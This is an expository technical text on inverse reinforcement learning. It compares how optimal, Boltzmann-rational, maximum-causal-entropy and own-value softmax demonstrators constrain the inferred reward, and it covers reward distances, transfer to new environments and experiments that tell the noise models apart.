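Developers use this objective to tune language models. A state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). π_ref is usually the model before tuning, and the penalty keeps the tuned model close to π_ref. Direct preference optimization tunes a model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and its users call (1/β) log(π/π_ref) the model's implicit reward.

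If the tuned model is optimal for the objective, the inversion formula implies that the implicit rewards of a response's tokens add up to its total reward minus V(prompt). The intermediate values cancel because adding a token is deterministic and there is no discounting. Two responses to the same prompt with implicit totals of 3 and 1 therefore differ in true reward by 2. Responses to different prompts cannot be compared this way, because V(prompt) may differ.

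The implicit reward of a single token is harder to interpret. In the two-room task with a uniform reference policy, the implicit reward is 0.206 for going right and −0.260 for going left, although neither move has any true reward. These implicit rewards reflect the values of the rooms the moves lead to. Similarly, a token may have a high implicit reward because it is good in itself or because it makes a good response easier to complete.

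An implicit reward also doesn't show that a model was trained to pursue anything. The formula gives one for any two policies that assign every token a positive probability, including two models that only learned to imitate text. The implicit reward also depends on the reference. A model identical to its reference has an implicit reward of zero everywhere, even if its behaviour seems to show strong preferences.

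### General state and action spaces

So far, the demonstrator has had finitely many actions. A driver choosing a speed or a steering angle has infinitely many, and the probability of any exact value is normally zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to such cases, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards, by replacing the sum in the soft value with an integral and the action probabilities with densities. Two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, except on a set of state-action pairs with total probability zero. The scaled logarithm of the density is again a reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior, with V = 0.

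The integral requires a reference measure, which sets the weight of each range of actions and affects the inferred reward. Suppose a driver picks all speeds between 10 and 90 km/h equally often, and β = 1. An observer whose measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of speed infers that the driver has no preference among these speeds. If the measure instead gives equal weight to equal ranges of kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, the density at 10 km/h is nine times that at 90 km/h, and the observer infers that the lower speed is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more. With finitely many actions, counting each action once is also a choice of measure, though an easy one to overlook.

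Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study how much data the observer needs when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With unlimited data, a simulated demonstrator using the best-fitting weights collects the same expected total of each feature as the real one, provided some choice of weights explains the real one's behaviour. Limiting the reward to a few features can remove the shaping ambiguity. In the two-room task, suppose the only unknown weights are for the first action in room A and for being in room B, and all other rewards are zero. The MCE demonstrator's behaviour then determines the weights as 2 and 1.9. If the observer adds a third weight for going right, the behaviour determines only the sum of that weight and the weight for room B.

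Whether such an ambiguity exists does not depend on the true weights, so an observer who knows the environment can check for it before collecting any data. If there is none, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The proof covers a method that chooses the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to the best achievable total of reward and entropy. In environments without chance, this is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. With random transitions, the two methods can differ on a finite record, because the first is also affected by the demonstrator's good or bad luck. The likelihood method avoids this but can be a non-convex problem, which is generally harder to solve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can both make the best use of the data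 and run efficiently when transitions are random.

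## Comparing what the three demonstrators leave undetermined

An observer of either noisy demonstrator can recover the reward up to one free value per state. With an optimal demonstrator, the observer also cannot determine how bad each inferior action is. Whether the extra information from a noisy demonstrator matters depends on how the observer will use the reward.

### Finer and coarser partitions

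The invariance partition of a demonstrator model f refines that of a model g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Each class of g is then a union of classes of f. Skalse and colleagues call f no more ambiguous than g in this case, and strictly less ambiguous if the converse fails.

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models partition rewards in the same way. Under both, two rewards share a class exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For example, the original two-room reward and the reward A*, for which V = 0, share a class. Under either reward, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left with probability 0.525 and an MCE demonstrator with probability 0.386. Because the models assign different policies to the same class, an observer still has to know which model applies.

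This shared partition refines that of the maximally supportive optimal demonstrator, because rewards with the same value gaps also have the same best actions. The refinement is strict, because doubling a reward keeps the best actions but changes the gaps. In the two-room task, the optimal model has 27 classes, while the noisy models have infinitely many, one for each combination of log-odds in the three states.

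The table counts how many numbers each model leaves free when rewards have the form r(s,a).

| Demonstrator | Changes that preserve its behaviour | Numbers left free | Two-room task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE, β known | Shaping | One per state | 3 of 6 |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE, β unknown | Shaping and positive scaling | One per state, plus one | 4 of 6 |
| Optimal, maximally supportive | Any optimality-preserving transformation | One per state, plus one per inferior action | 5 of 6 |
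| Optimal, weak reading | Any change that keeps the demonstrated actions optimal | One per state, plus one per action never taken | 6 of 6 |

The two-room task has two inferior actions, going right and the second action in room A, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. Their gaps must be positive, so each gap can vary in only one direction from zero. The last row assumes a demonstrator who always takes the first action in room B. On the weak reading, this implies only r(B1) ≥ r(B2), so no equation between rewards remains.

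An optimal demonstrator provides equations only when actions tie for best. In a task with 10 states, 4 actions in each and a single best action everywhere, no actions tie, so all 40 rewards are free, subject to inequalities. A noisy demonstrator in the same task provides 30 equations, which leaves 10 rewards free. If rewards also depend on the next state, there are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 rewards, but a noisy policy still provides only 30 equations, so 370 rewards are free.

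The noisy models depend on the scale of the reward, and Skalse and Abate show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a demonstrator's policy varies continuously with the reward but ignores positive scaling. Multiplying a reward by smaller and smaller positive factors brings it towards zero without changing the policy, so by continuity the policy must be the one for the zero reward. This holds for every reward, so the demonstrator always behaves the same way. An optimal demonstrator can ignore scale because its behaviour changes discontinuously with the reward. For example, a value gap of 0.001 is enough to make it abandon an action completely.

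### Matching the ambiguity to the use

Anything we can compute from a reward has an invariance partition. For example, let g map a reward to the set of optimal policies for the same environment. An observer who learns from f can safely compute g if the partition of f refines that of g, because every reward that fits the behaviour then gives the same set of optimal policies.

All three demonstrators pass this test for planning in the same environment, provided the optimal one is maximally supportive. Otherwise, the observer may not recover the full set of optimal policies. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the first action in room B, whether it is better than the second or equally good. An observer who infers a tie might let a new agent take the second action, which could be worse.

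Refinement also orders other sources of information about rewards. Skalse and colleagues arrange them in a lattice, a diagram in which each source lies above everything that can be computed from it. For the objects here, part of the lattice is a simple chain:

optimal Q-values → noisy policy → ranking of all policies → set of optimal policies

If one item in the chain is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every item after it. For example, an observer who knows only the set of optimal policies cannot reconstruct the ranking of the other policies.

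The full lattice branches because some sources reveal different things. In a stochastic environment, Q-values reveal an action's average reward but not how that reward is divided among the possible next states. The total returns of individual episodes reveal more about that division but less about how reward is spread over time. Neither source refines the other, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

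Comparisons between trajectories can look detailed and still be insufficient even for planning, even if the person making them never errs. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, another gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. The second action is better, with an average reward of 1.5. If we replace the 3 with 1.5, its average falls to 0.75 and the first action becomes better. The person's comparisons don't change, because zero still ranks lowest, followed by the certain reward and then the larger prize. An optimal demonstrator's choice between the two actions would show which one is better.

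### Ranking all policies

An observer may need to compare policies that are not optimal. Skalse and colleagues point out that people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to recover the policy order, which ranks all policies by expected total reward. The table compares three rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator in the two-room task.

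| Policy | Original | A* (V = 0) | Taste for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then first action | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Right, then either action | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Left, then second action | 0 | −2 | 4.99 |

The reward A* also fits a noisy demonstrator, and it preserves the ranking of policies because it lowers every total by 2. The taste-for-left reward has the same best policy as the original reward but reverses the order of the other two. This would matter for a robot that cannot tell the actions in room A apart and takes each half the time. Under the original reward, going left would give it an average of 1 and going right would give it 1.9, so it should go right. If it optimized the taste-for-left reward, it would go left.

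The full policy order includes policies that randomise, so it constrains the relative values of policies as well as their ranking. Suppose a policy always goes left, then takes the first action in room A with probability 0.95. Its expected total is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, the same as going right. Any reward that ranks all policies correctly must preserve this tie, so it must place the value of going right 95% of the way from the worst policy's value to the best's. Only the zero point and scale of these values remain undetermined. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two rewards give the same policy order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

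Either noisy demonstrator therefore determines the policy order. An optimal demonstrator generally does not, and Skalse and Abate show that counterexamples exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. An optimal demonstrator can still determine the policy order for particular rewards. If only one action in the whole task is inferior, its value gap is the only free number besides shaping, and changing that gap only rescales the reward, which leaves the policy order unchanged.

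If a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator uses the same β everywhere, the observer can recover the ranking of policies without knowing β. The choice of β rescales all the gaps by the same factor, so the order of the policies stays the same.

The reward's scale matters when the observer has to weigh the reward against something outside the task. Suppose a device could prevent the demonstrator's mistakes in room A, which occur in 11.9% of visits. The device would raise the expected reward by 0.238 per visit if β = 1 and by 0.119 if β = 2, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether it is worth a price of 0.2 per visit.

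### When is an inferred reward close enough?

With a finite record, even the right model gives only an approximate reward, so the observer needs a way to measure the error. The sum of squared differences between two rewards is a poor measure, because it can be large for a reward and its double, which rank all policies identically, and is small for a tiny reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders.

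STARC distances (from "standardised reward comparison") remove the differences that don't affect the ranking before comparing two rewards. The version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard has three steps:

1. Replace each reward by the one with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
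3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

For the original two-room reward, the first step gives the same values that the Bayesian estimate converged to earlier, such as 0.85 and −1.15 in room A, because the estimate's normal prior also favoured the smallest sum of squares. The final distance lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 between a reward and its negative, unless all policies are equally good under that reward.

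| Reward compared with the original | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original doubled | 3.3 | 0 |
| Toll, repaired to give the right value gaps | 171.1 | 0 |
| Toll | 171.6 | 0.36 |
| Taste for left | 6.0 | 0.82 |

The straight-line distance makes the repaired toll look much worse than the taste for left, although only the repaired toll ranks the policies correctly.

STARC distances also limit how much an observer can lose by trusting the wrong reward. Suppose the inferred reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, so the observer switches from π₁ to π₂. If J(π) is the expected total of a policy under the true reward, then

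J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

where U is a constant for the given environment and discount. Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for the worst possible switch. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

The constants matter when interpreting a particular distance. The toll reward gives a total of −1 both to going right and to going left then taking the second action. An observer who trusts this reward might switch from going right to the other option and lose 1.9, which is 95% of the range of true returns, even though the distance is only 0.36.

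Any two rewards that fit the same noisy policy are at distance 0 from each other. In the two-room task, rewards that fit the optimal demonstrator can be up to 0.83 apart. At the extremes, these rewards put almost all the importance on either the choice of corridor or the choice in room A. Skalse and Abate expect such differences to be large in most environments.

### Using the reward in a different environment

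The guarantees so far apply only if the transition probabilities and the discount stay the same. If either changes, none of the three demonstrators provides enough information even to guarantee an optimal policy.

The problem is most severe when rewards may depend on the next state. The earlier action leads to state x or y with probability ½ each and has an average reward of 2. Suppose the probability of x is 0.51 in a new environment. Rewards of −598 for reaching x and 602 for reaching y still average 2 in the old environment, but they average −10 in the new one. Other pairs of rewards that fit the old environment could give any other average in the new one, because the old environment provides only one equation for two unknown rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the old behaviour does not constrain the average reward in the new environment for any state and action whose transition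 probabilities change.

Such reversals do not require extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose edges wrap around and whose floor is slippery. An agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose the first reward gives 1 for any rightward movement, including diagonals, and −1 for any leftward movement. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward movements. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves in the direction it intends, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

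Rewards that fit the old behaviour can be almost 1 apart in STARC distance after even a tiny change in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that this holds for every true reward, so assuming that the true reward is an ordinary one does not avoid the problem. A rule for picking one fitting reward helps only a little, because if two fitting rewards are almost 1 apart, any reward it returns must be almost ½ or more away from at least one of them.

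These results rely on S′-redistribution, so they no longer apply if the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and action. But the observer still cannot rule out shaping, which adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to r(s,a), with the average taken over the next states in the old environment. This alone can mislead. Take the original two-room reward and let Φ be 50 in room B and 0 elsewhere. Going right now gives 50, and both actions in room B give 1.9 − 50 = −48.1. The total is still 1.9, so the reward fits all three demonstrators. Now suppose that in a new building, going right leads to room A one time in a hundred:

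- Under the original reward, going right is worth 0.99 × 1.9 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.901, so left is still better, with a value of 2.
- Under the shaped reward, going right is worth 50 + 0.99 × (−48.1) + 0.01 × 2 = 2.401, so right appears better.

The mistake costs only 0.099 here because the rooms are almost equally good. A larger Φ could reverse a much larger difference.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every MDP. In their version, the added reward depends on the next state, so the agent receives the 50 only when it enters room B. With that reward, going right in the new building would be worth 1.901 again. The shaped r(s,a) gives the 50 for going right, even when that leads to room A. In the old building, going right always led to room B, so the observer could not tell these two rewards apart.

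Restricting rewards to the form r(s,a) does not help when the discount changes either, because that problem comes from shaping. The Boltzmann-rational example with discounts of 0.9 and 1 used rewards of this form, and a similar error is possible with the other two demonstrators.

Knowing part of the reward can make transfer safe. If the observer of a noisy demonstrator knows that neither corridor gives any reward, then Φ must be the same at the start and in both rooms. The rewards in the rooms are then determined up to one constant added to all of them. An observer with the right noise model and β can correctly predict what happens if someone swaps the corridors or if one of them occasionally leads to the wrong room. But if the demonstrator enjoys walking down one of the corridors, an observer who assumes both are neutral will wrongly attribute that enjoyment to the rooms.

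Demonstrations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which two maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant.

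## Deciding whether a noisy demonstrator anticipates its own noise

An observer of a noisy demonstrator has to choose a noise model before inferring any rewards. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator ignores its later mistakes. In the MCE and own-value softmax models, it expects to act randomly. The MCE demonstrator also values that randomness, while the own-value softmax demonstrator values only the rewards it will collect.

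### What each demonstrator thinks a room is worth

In both rooms of the two-room task, all three demonstrators behave identically because the task ends after the action taken there. With β = 1, they take the first action in room A with probability 0.881 and choose between the actions in room B with equal probability. They differ only at the start, where each compares its own estimates of the rooms' values.

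| Demonstrator | Value of room A | Value of room B | Difference | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Own-value softmax | 1.762 | 1.9 | −0.138 | 0.465 |
| MCE | 2.127 | 2.593 | −0.466 | 0.386 |

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values room A at 2 because it assumes it will take the first action there, but it takes the second action in 11.9% of visits and collects 1.762 on average. The own-value softmax demonstrator values room A at this average, which is lower than the 1.9 it is sure to get in room B, so it usually goes right. The MCE demonstrator also counts its entropy bonus, which is larger in room B.

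Going left is optimal only for an agent that plays room A correctly. These demonstrators make enough mistakes in room A that they would do better to go right, and those that go right more often earn more. The average reward per episode is 1.827 for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, 1.836 for the own-value softmax demonstrator and 1.847 for the MCE demonstrator.

This complicates the train example that Skalse and Abate use to motivate the MCE model, in which a cautious traveller prefers a direct train to a faster route with connections. Suppose that making the connection is worth 2, missing it is worth 0, and the direct train is worth 1.9 and involves no further choices. The own-value softmax traveller takes the connecting route with probability 0.465, so it chooses the direct train more often than not, as in the story. But the MCE traveller takes the connecting route with probability 0.556,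 which is more often than the Boltzmann-rational traveller does (0.525).

This is because the soft value of a state is never lower than the value of its best action. An MCE traveller treats the chance to miss the connection as one more option, which raises the value of the route from 2 to 2.127. The traveller prefers the direct train only if it also offers a harmless choice, such as one between two equally good seats, which would lower the probability of taking the connecting route to 0.386. Skalse and Abate claim only a rough match. The own-value softmax captures the traveller's caution more directly, because it lowers the value of a plan by exactly the expected loss from the traveller's mistakes.

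### Inferring rewards from an own-value softmax demonstrator

Let Q and V be the values of the demonstrator's own policy π, so that π is a softmax over βQ. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = βQ(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

Now average both sides over the actions, weighted by π. The left side becomes −H(s), where H(s) is the entropy of the demonstrator's choice in state s, and the Q-values average to V(s):

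−H(s) = βV(s) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

Subtracting this equation from the previous one removes the sum and leaves the advantage:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = (1/β)[log π(a|s) + H(s)]

In room A the entropy is 0.365, so the advantages are −0.127 + 0.365 = 0.238 and −2.127 + 0.365 = −1.762. Adding the room's average value of 1.762 gives back the rewards of 2 and 0.

As with the other noisy demonstrators, the observer can pick any V and calculate a reward from it. The formulas for all three differ only in a term c(s), which is the same for every action in a state:

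r(s,a) = (1/β)[log π(a|s) + c(s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

| Demonstrator | c(s) |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in s |
| Own-value softmax | H(s) |
| MCE | 0 |

The own-value formula is correct because its advantages average to zero under π. This makes V the value function of π under the new reward, so the softmax gives π back. Any two rewards that fit the same own-value softmax policy differ by potential shaping, so this demonstrator also leaves one free value per state.

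### One reward can have several own-value softmax policies

In a task with a fixed number of steps, there is only one own-value softmax policy, and we can find it by working backwards from the last step. If the number of steps isn't fixed and the demonstrator can return to a state, there can be more than one, because the demonstrator's expectations about how it will act can be self-fulfilling.

For example, suppose there is a single state with γ = 0.98 and β = 1. Quitting gives 0 and ends the task, while continuing gives 0.2 and returns to the same state. A demonstrator that expects to continue with probability 0.627 at each step values the state at 0.325. Continuing is then worth 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.325 = 0.519, and the softmax gives a probability of 0.627, as expected. But a demonstrator that expects to continue with probability 0.99995 values the state at 9.98, and this expectation is correct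 too. The pessimist quits after a few steps because it expects to quit soon anyway, while the optimist usually carries on for thousands of steps. (There is also a self-consistent policy with probability 0.952, but it is unstable: if the demonstrator's expectation is slightly off and it keeps revising it, it moves towards one of the other two.)

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe is the first published example of this problem. Their task has two states, one of them terminal, and γ = 0.98. For a range of β, two sets of Q-values are each consistent with the softmax policy they produce. They also ran SARSA, which updates each Q-value using the next action the agent takes. With β = 16.55, its estimates never settled because random variation in the updates kept moving them between the two solutions.

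The proof that an MCE policy is unique relied on the fact that the log of a sum of exponentials never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. A softmax-weighted average can change by more. With β = 1 and Q-values of 3 and 0, the average is 2.858. Raising the 3 to 3.1 raises the average by 0.109, because the better action becomes both more valuable and more likely.

The reward alone does not determine which policy the demonstrator follows, which makes behaviour harder to predict from the reward. Inferring the reward from a known policy is no harder, because the pessimist's policy and the optimist's policy are consistent with the same class of rewards related by shaping. The model is also not a function from rewards to policies, so it has no invariance partition until someone adds a rule for choosing among the policies.

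Asadi and Littman suggest replacing the softmax average with an operator they call mellowmax:

(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωQ)]

The mellowmax is the soft value minus (log n)/ω, where n is the number of actions and ω plays the role of β. Using it guarantees a single solution. In each state, the agent follows a softmax policy whose average Q-value equals the mellowmax, so β varies between states. In room A with ω = 1, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.717, as if its β were 0.46. An observer who assumed β = 1 would infer a gap of 0.93 instead of 2.

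### Naive and sophisticated planners

Behavioural economists make a similar distinction for people whose preferences change over time, like the person in the gym example who no longer wants to exercise after buying a membership. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate describe three ways to plan in this situation. A naive planner buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying the membership. A resolute planner buys the membership and exercises anyway, sticking to its original preferences.

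In these terms, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is naive about its own mistakes and an own-value softmax demonstrator is sophisticated about them. But a person can foresee a change of mind without foreseeing random errors, as in Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-sophisticated model, which applies a softmax to the Q-values of a sophisticated planner who makes no errors. With β = 1, this model gives a probability of 0.27 for buying the membership, compared with 0.73 for a naive person. Someone who also foresees their own noise knows they will exercise 27% of the time, and buys with probability 0.39.

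With exponential discounting, preferences do not change over time, and the Boltzmann-sophisticated model reduces to the Boltzmann-rational one. Skalse and Abate do not try to decide which of their models fits people best. They mention earlier work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman on inferring preferences from hyperbolic discounters. For those models too, an observer should check separately whether the person foresees changes in their preferences and whether they foresee their own noise.

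The own-value softmax demonstrator is a special case of the agent quantal response equilibrium from game theory, with one player and softmax noise. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) define this equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. Its players make noisy choices and assume that the other players do too. Each player also treats their future self as an independent player whose action probabilities they know, as the encyclopedia article *Quantal response equilibrium* explains.

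Decision theorists have also asked what observable choices would justify such a model. Ke's (2015) doctoral dissertation derives a model of a decision maker who rationally anticipates future mistakes and may therefore be averse to making choices. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) gives conditions under which an observer can separate such a person's true preferences from their tendency to make errors. The softmax is the special case in which a suitable measure of error-proneness is constant.

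### How much is an extra option worth?

The models also disagree about whether a demonstrator likes having more options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study this with a parameter κ, which measures dislike of large sets of options. In a state with n actions, and with β = 1, the demonstrator's value is

log Σ exp(Q) − κ log n

When κ = 0, this is the MCE demonstrator, which always prefers to have another option. When κ = 1, a demonstrator with n options wants to remove any option it would choose with probability below 1/n. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call this case error-averse. The value formula for κ = 1 is the same as mellowmax and the soft value with a uniform reference policy.

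An error-averse demonstrator still differs from an own-value softmax demonstrator because it behaves as if it were penalized for steering its choices away from pure chance. In room A, it expects a reward of 1.762 and subtracts a penalty of 0.328, so it values the room at 1.434. The own-value softmax demonstrator subtracts no penalty and values the room at 1.762.

The table shows how often each demonstrator goes left when the number of actions in the rooms changes.

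| Rewards in room A | Rewards in room B | Boltzmann-rational | Own-value softmax | MCE (κ = 0) | Error-averse (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.9, two actions | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.9, one action | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.556 | 0.386 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.9, ten actions | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.111 | 0.386 |
| 2 only | 1.9, two actions | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.525 |
| 2 and ten 0s | 1.9, two actions | 0.525 | 0.259 | 0.565 | 0.191 |

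The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left equally often in every row because it considers only the best action in each room. Adding good actions to room B makes only the MCE demonstrator choose that room more often. Adding worthless actions to room A makes the own-value softmax and error-averse demonstrators choose it less often, because they expect to take those actions by accident. The MCE demonstrator instead chooses room A more often.

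That last effect is hard to defend if the extra actions are copies of each other. Suppose the ten worthless actions in room A are identical buttons that do nothing. The MCE demonstrator goes left more often because of them, although they give it nothing new to do. Preferring more options makes sense if the randomness comes from real payoffs that the observer cannot see, as in the dynamic discrete choice model, because each extra option is another chance of a good payoff. But identical buttons are unlikely to have independent payoffs.

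Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great choice to one that also includes several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. In one of their examples, a reader who does not subscribe to a magazine has to decide about each issue separately, but can skip the dull ones. If she would skip 30% of the issues, then ignoring prices, she is more likely than not to subscribe when κ is above 0.51. With a lower κ, she prefers to keep the choice open.

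The parameter also affects when a person wants to decide. If κ = 0 and she discounts the future, she prefers to decide early, because choosing benefits her and she wants that benefit sooner. If κ is 1 or more, choosing makes her worse off, so she prefers to put it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest using these timing preferences to estimate κ without comparing menus of different sizes, though this works only if the model is otherwise correct.

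### Why one environment cannot settle the matter

Suppose an observer records a demonstrator going left with probability 0.386 and taking the first action in room A with probability 0.881. The observer knows that β = 1 and that the rooms give rewards of 2, 0 and 1.9, but doesn't know whether the demonstrator likes one corridor more than the other. Any of the three models can explain the behaviour:

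| Demonstrator | Extra reward for going right |
|---|---|
| MCE | 0 |
| Own-value softmax | 0.328 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.566 |

More data would not distinguish the three explanations, because they predict the same action frequencies in every state. This holds in general because the Boltzmann-rational model can fit any policy that uses every action, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also states, and the formula with c(s) extends the result to the other two models.

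A good fit is therefore no evidence for a noise model when the rewards are unrestricted. If the observer limits the reward to a few features, some models may fail to fit, but the test is then reliable only if those features are chosen well. An observer who assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the corridor would conclude that the demonstrator above is MCE, and would be wrong if it was Boltzmann-rational and liked the right-hand corridor.

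### Tests with known payoffs

The easiest way to tell the models apart is to watch the demonstrator when its rewards are known, for example because an experimenter pays them. In the two-room task, an observer can first estimate β from the choice frequencies in room A, since all the models agree there. The choice at the start then shows which model is right. Separating a probability of 0.525 from one of 0.386 takes about 100 starts, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. It takes about 300 starts to separate 0.465 from 0.386, and about 550 to separate 0.525 from 0.465.

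These numbers assume that the observer has estimated β accurately and that β is the same in every state. If β might vary, the direction of the preference is safer evidence than its exact strength. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the better action more often at any β, so a demonstrator that goes left less than half the time cannot be Boltzmann-rational. But going left more than half the time does not prove that a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. With β = 2, an own-value softmax demonstrator makes few enough mistakes in room A to prefer going left, with probability 0.532, close to the Boltzmann-rational figure of 0.550. The MCE demonstrator still goes left with probability only 0.383.

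People may also care about things the experimenter does not pay for, such as finishing quickly or trying out both rooms. A strong preference of this kind would bias the test in the same way as a preference for a corridor.

### Tests with a second environment

An observer who does not know the rewards can change the environment while keeping the rewards the same, but not every change distinguishes the two kinds of demonstrator. If the corridors are swapped, an MCE demonstrator with the original rewards goes left with probability 0.614, which rules out a preference for the right-hand corridor. But an observer who does not know the level of the rewards in room A or room B can still explain both results with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, by supposing that the actions in room B give 2.466 instead of 1.9.

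A direct choice between the two prizes would expose the mistake. Suppose one button gives the reward from the first action in room A, another gives the reward from room B, and the task ends after one press. There is then no future to anticipate, so every noise model gives the same formula for the choice probabilities. Under the true rewards of 2 and 1.9, the demonstrator presses the room A button with probability 0.525, while the Boltzmann-rational explanation predicts 0.386. About one hundred choices would again be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

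The observer can also lock an action. If the second action in room A is no longer available, the value of the room changes from V to the Q-value of the first action, so it rises by that action's advantage. Each model calculates this advantage from frequencies the observer has already seen:

- Boltzmann-rational: the log-odds of going left should not change.
- Own-value softmax: they should rise by −0.127 + 0.365 = 0.238.
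- MCE: they should fall by 0.127.

We can make these predictions without knowing the rewards or β, because β cancels when the demonstrator turns the change in value into log-odds. The demonstrator does have to know about the lock before it chooses a corridor. The effects are small, so detecting the own-value softmax demonstrator's change from 0.465 to 0.525 would take about 1,100 starts with the lock and another 1,100 without it.

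Adding nine more worthless actions to room A gives a larger effect. It lowers an own-value softmax demonstrator's probability of going left from 0.465 to 0.259 and raises an MCE demonstrator's from 0.386 to 0.565. Detecting the change takes about 80 starts in each condition for the softmax demonstrator and about 120 for the MCE demonstrator.

This version also lets the observer check whether the demonstrator counts the new actions separately. If it does, the frequency of the first action in room A falls from 0.881 to 0.425. If it treats ten identical buttons as a single action, the frequency stays at 0.881 and its behavior at the start doesn't change under any of the models. Adding good actions to room B doesn't allow this check, because the demonstrator might spread its choices evenly over the ten buttons in either case.

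In larger tasks, the observer may not need such carefully designed changes. In the earlier example with 10 states and 40 unknown rewards, one policy provides only 30 equations, but policies from two environments provide 60. If the transitions differ enough, a wrong model usually cannot fit all 60. Changing the discount can help in the same way, but in the two-room task, like swapping the corridors, it separates the value of the corridors from the value of the rooms without showing how the demonstrator values its own randomness.

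These tests all compare softmax models with each other. If the demonstrator's errors follow some other pattern, or if it learns during the experiment, the tests may all fail, and the best-fitting model may be wrong.

### Agents with a known training method

For an artificial agent, the training method sometimes reveals whether the agent anticipates its own noise, so no tests are needed. Q-learning updates the value of each action using the highest Q-value in the next state, so it learns Q*. An agent that then picks actions with a softmax over these values is Boltzmann-rational. The expected SARSA update instead uses the softmax-weighted average of the next Q-values, as Asadi and Littman show. A SARSA agent with a fixed β is therefore an own-value softmax demonstrator if its estimates converge. An agent whose training objective includes an entropy bonus at every step is an MCE demonstrator.

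An appendix to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) agrees about Q-learning but links SARSA to the maximum-entropy policy. This seems to be a mistake, since the ordinary SARSA update has no entropy term. The link would be correct for a version of SARSA that added an entropy bonus to each reward.

Whether a demonstrator anticipates its own noise depends on whether the noise was present during training. If a developer trains an agent to act optimally and adds a softmax over its Q-values only at deployment, the agent's plans don't account for the noise, and it will behave like a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If the developer trains an MCE agent and then makes its choices less random, none of the models fits exactly, because its Q-values still reflect the old level of randomness.

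A model's name is a poor guide to which Q-values went into its softmax, so an observer reusing a published result should check. Giles and Chan's "Boltzmann planner" applies the softmax to the Q-values of its own policy, and they note that this may not define a unique policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan likewise use "Boltzmann-rational" for a softmax over the policy's own Q-values.

### Evidence from people

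Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested a noise model on people whose task reward was known. The model, which they call Boltzmann rationality, predicts actions with the maximum-entropy policy. They used recordings of pairs of people cooking and delivering soup together in three kitchen layouts of the game Overcooked. At each moment, a model had to predict a player's next action from the play so far.

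This model predicted the players no better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. The same was true of a policy optimised with reinforcement learning to play with a copy of itself. A model that imitated a separate set of human recordings did much better, so the players' behaviour was predictable.

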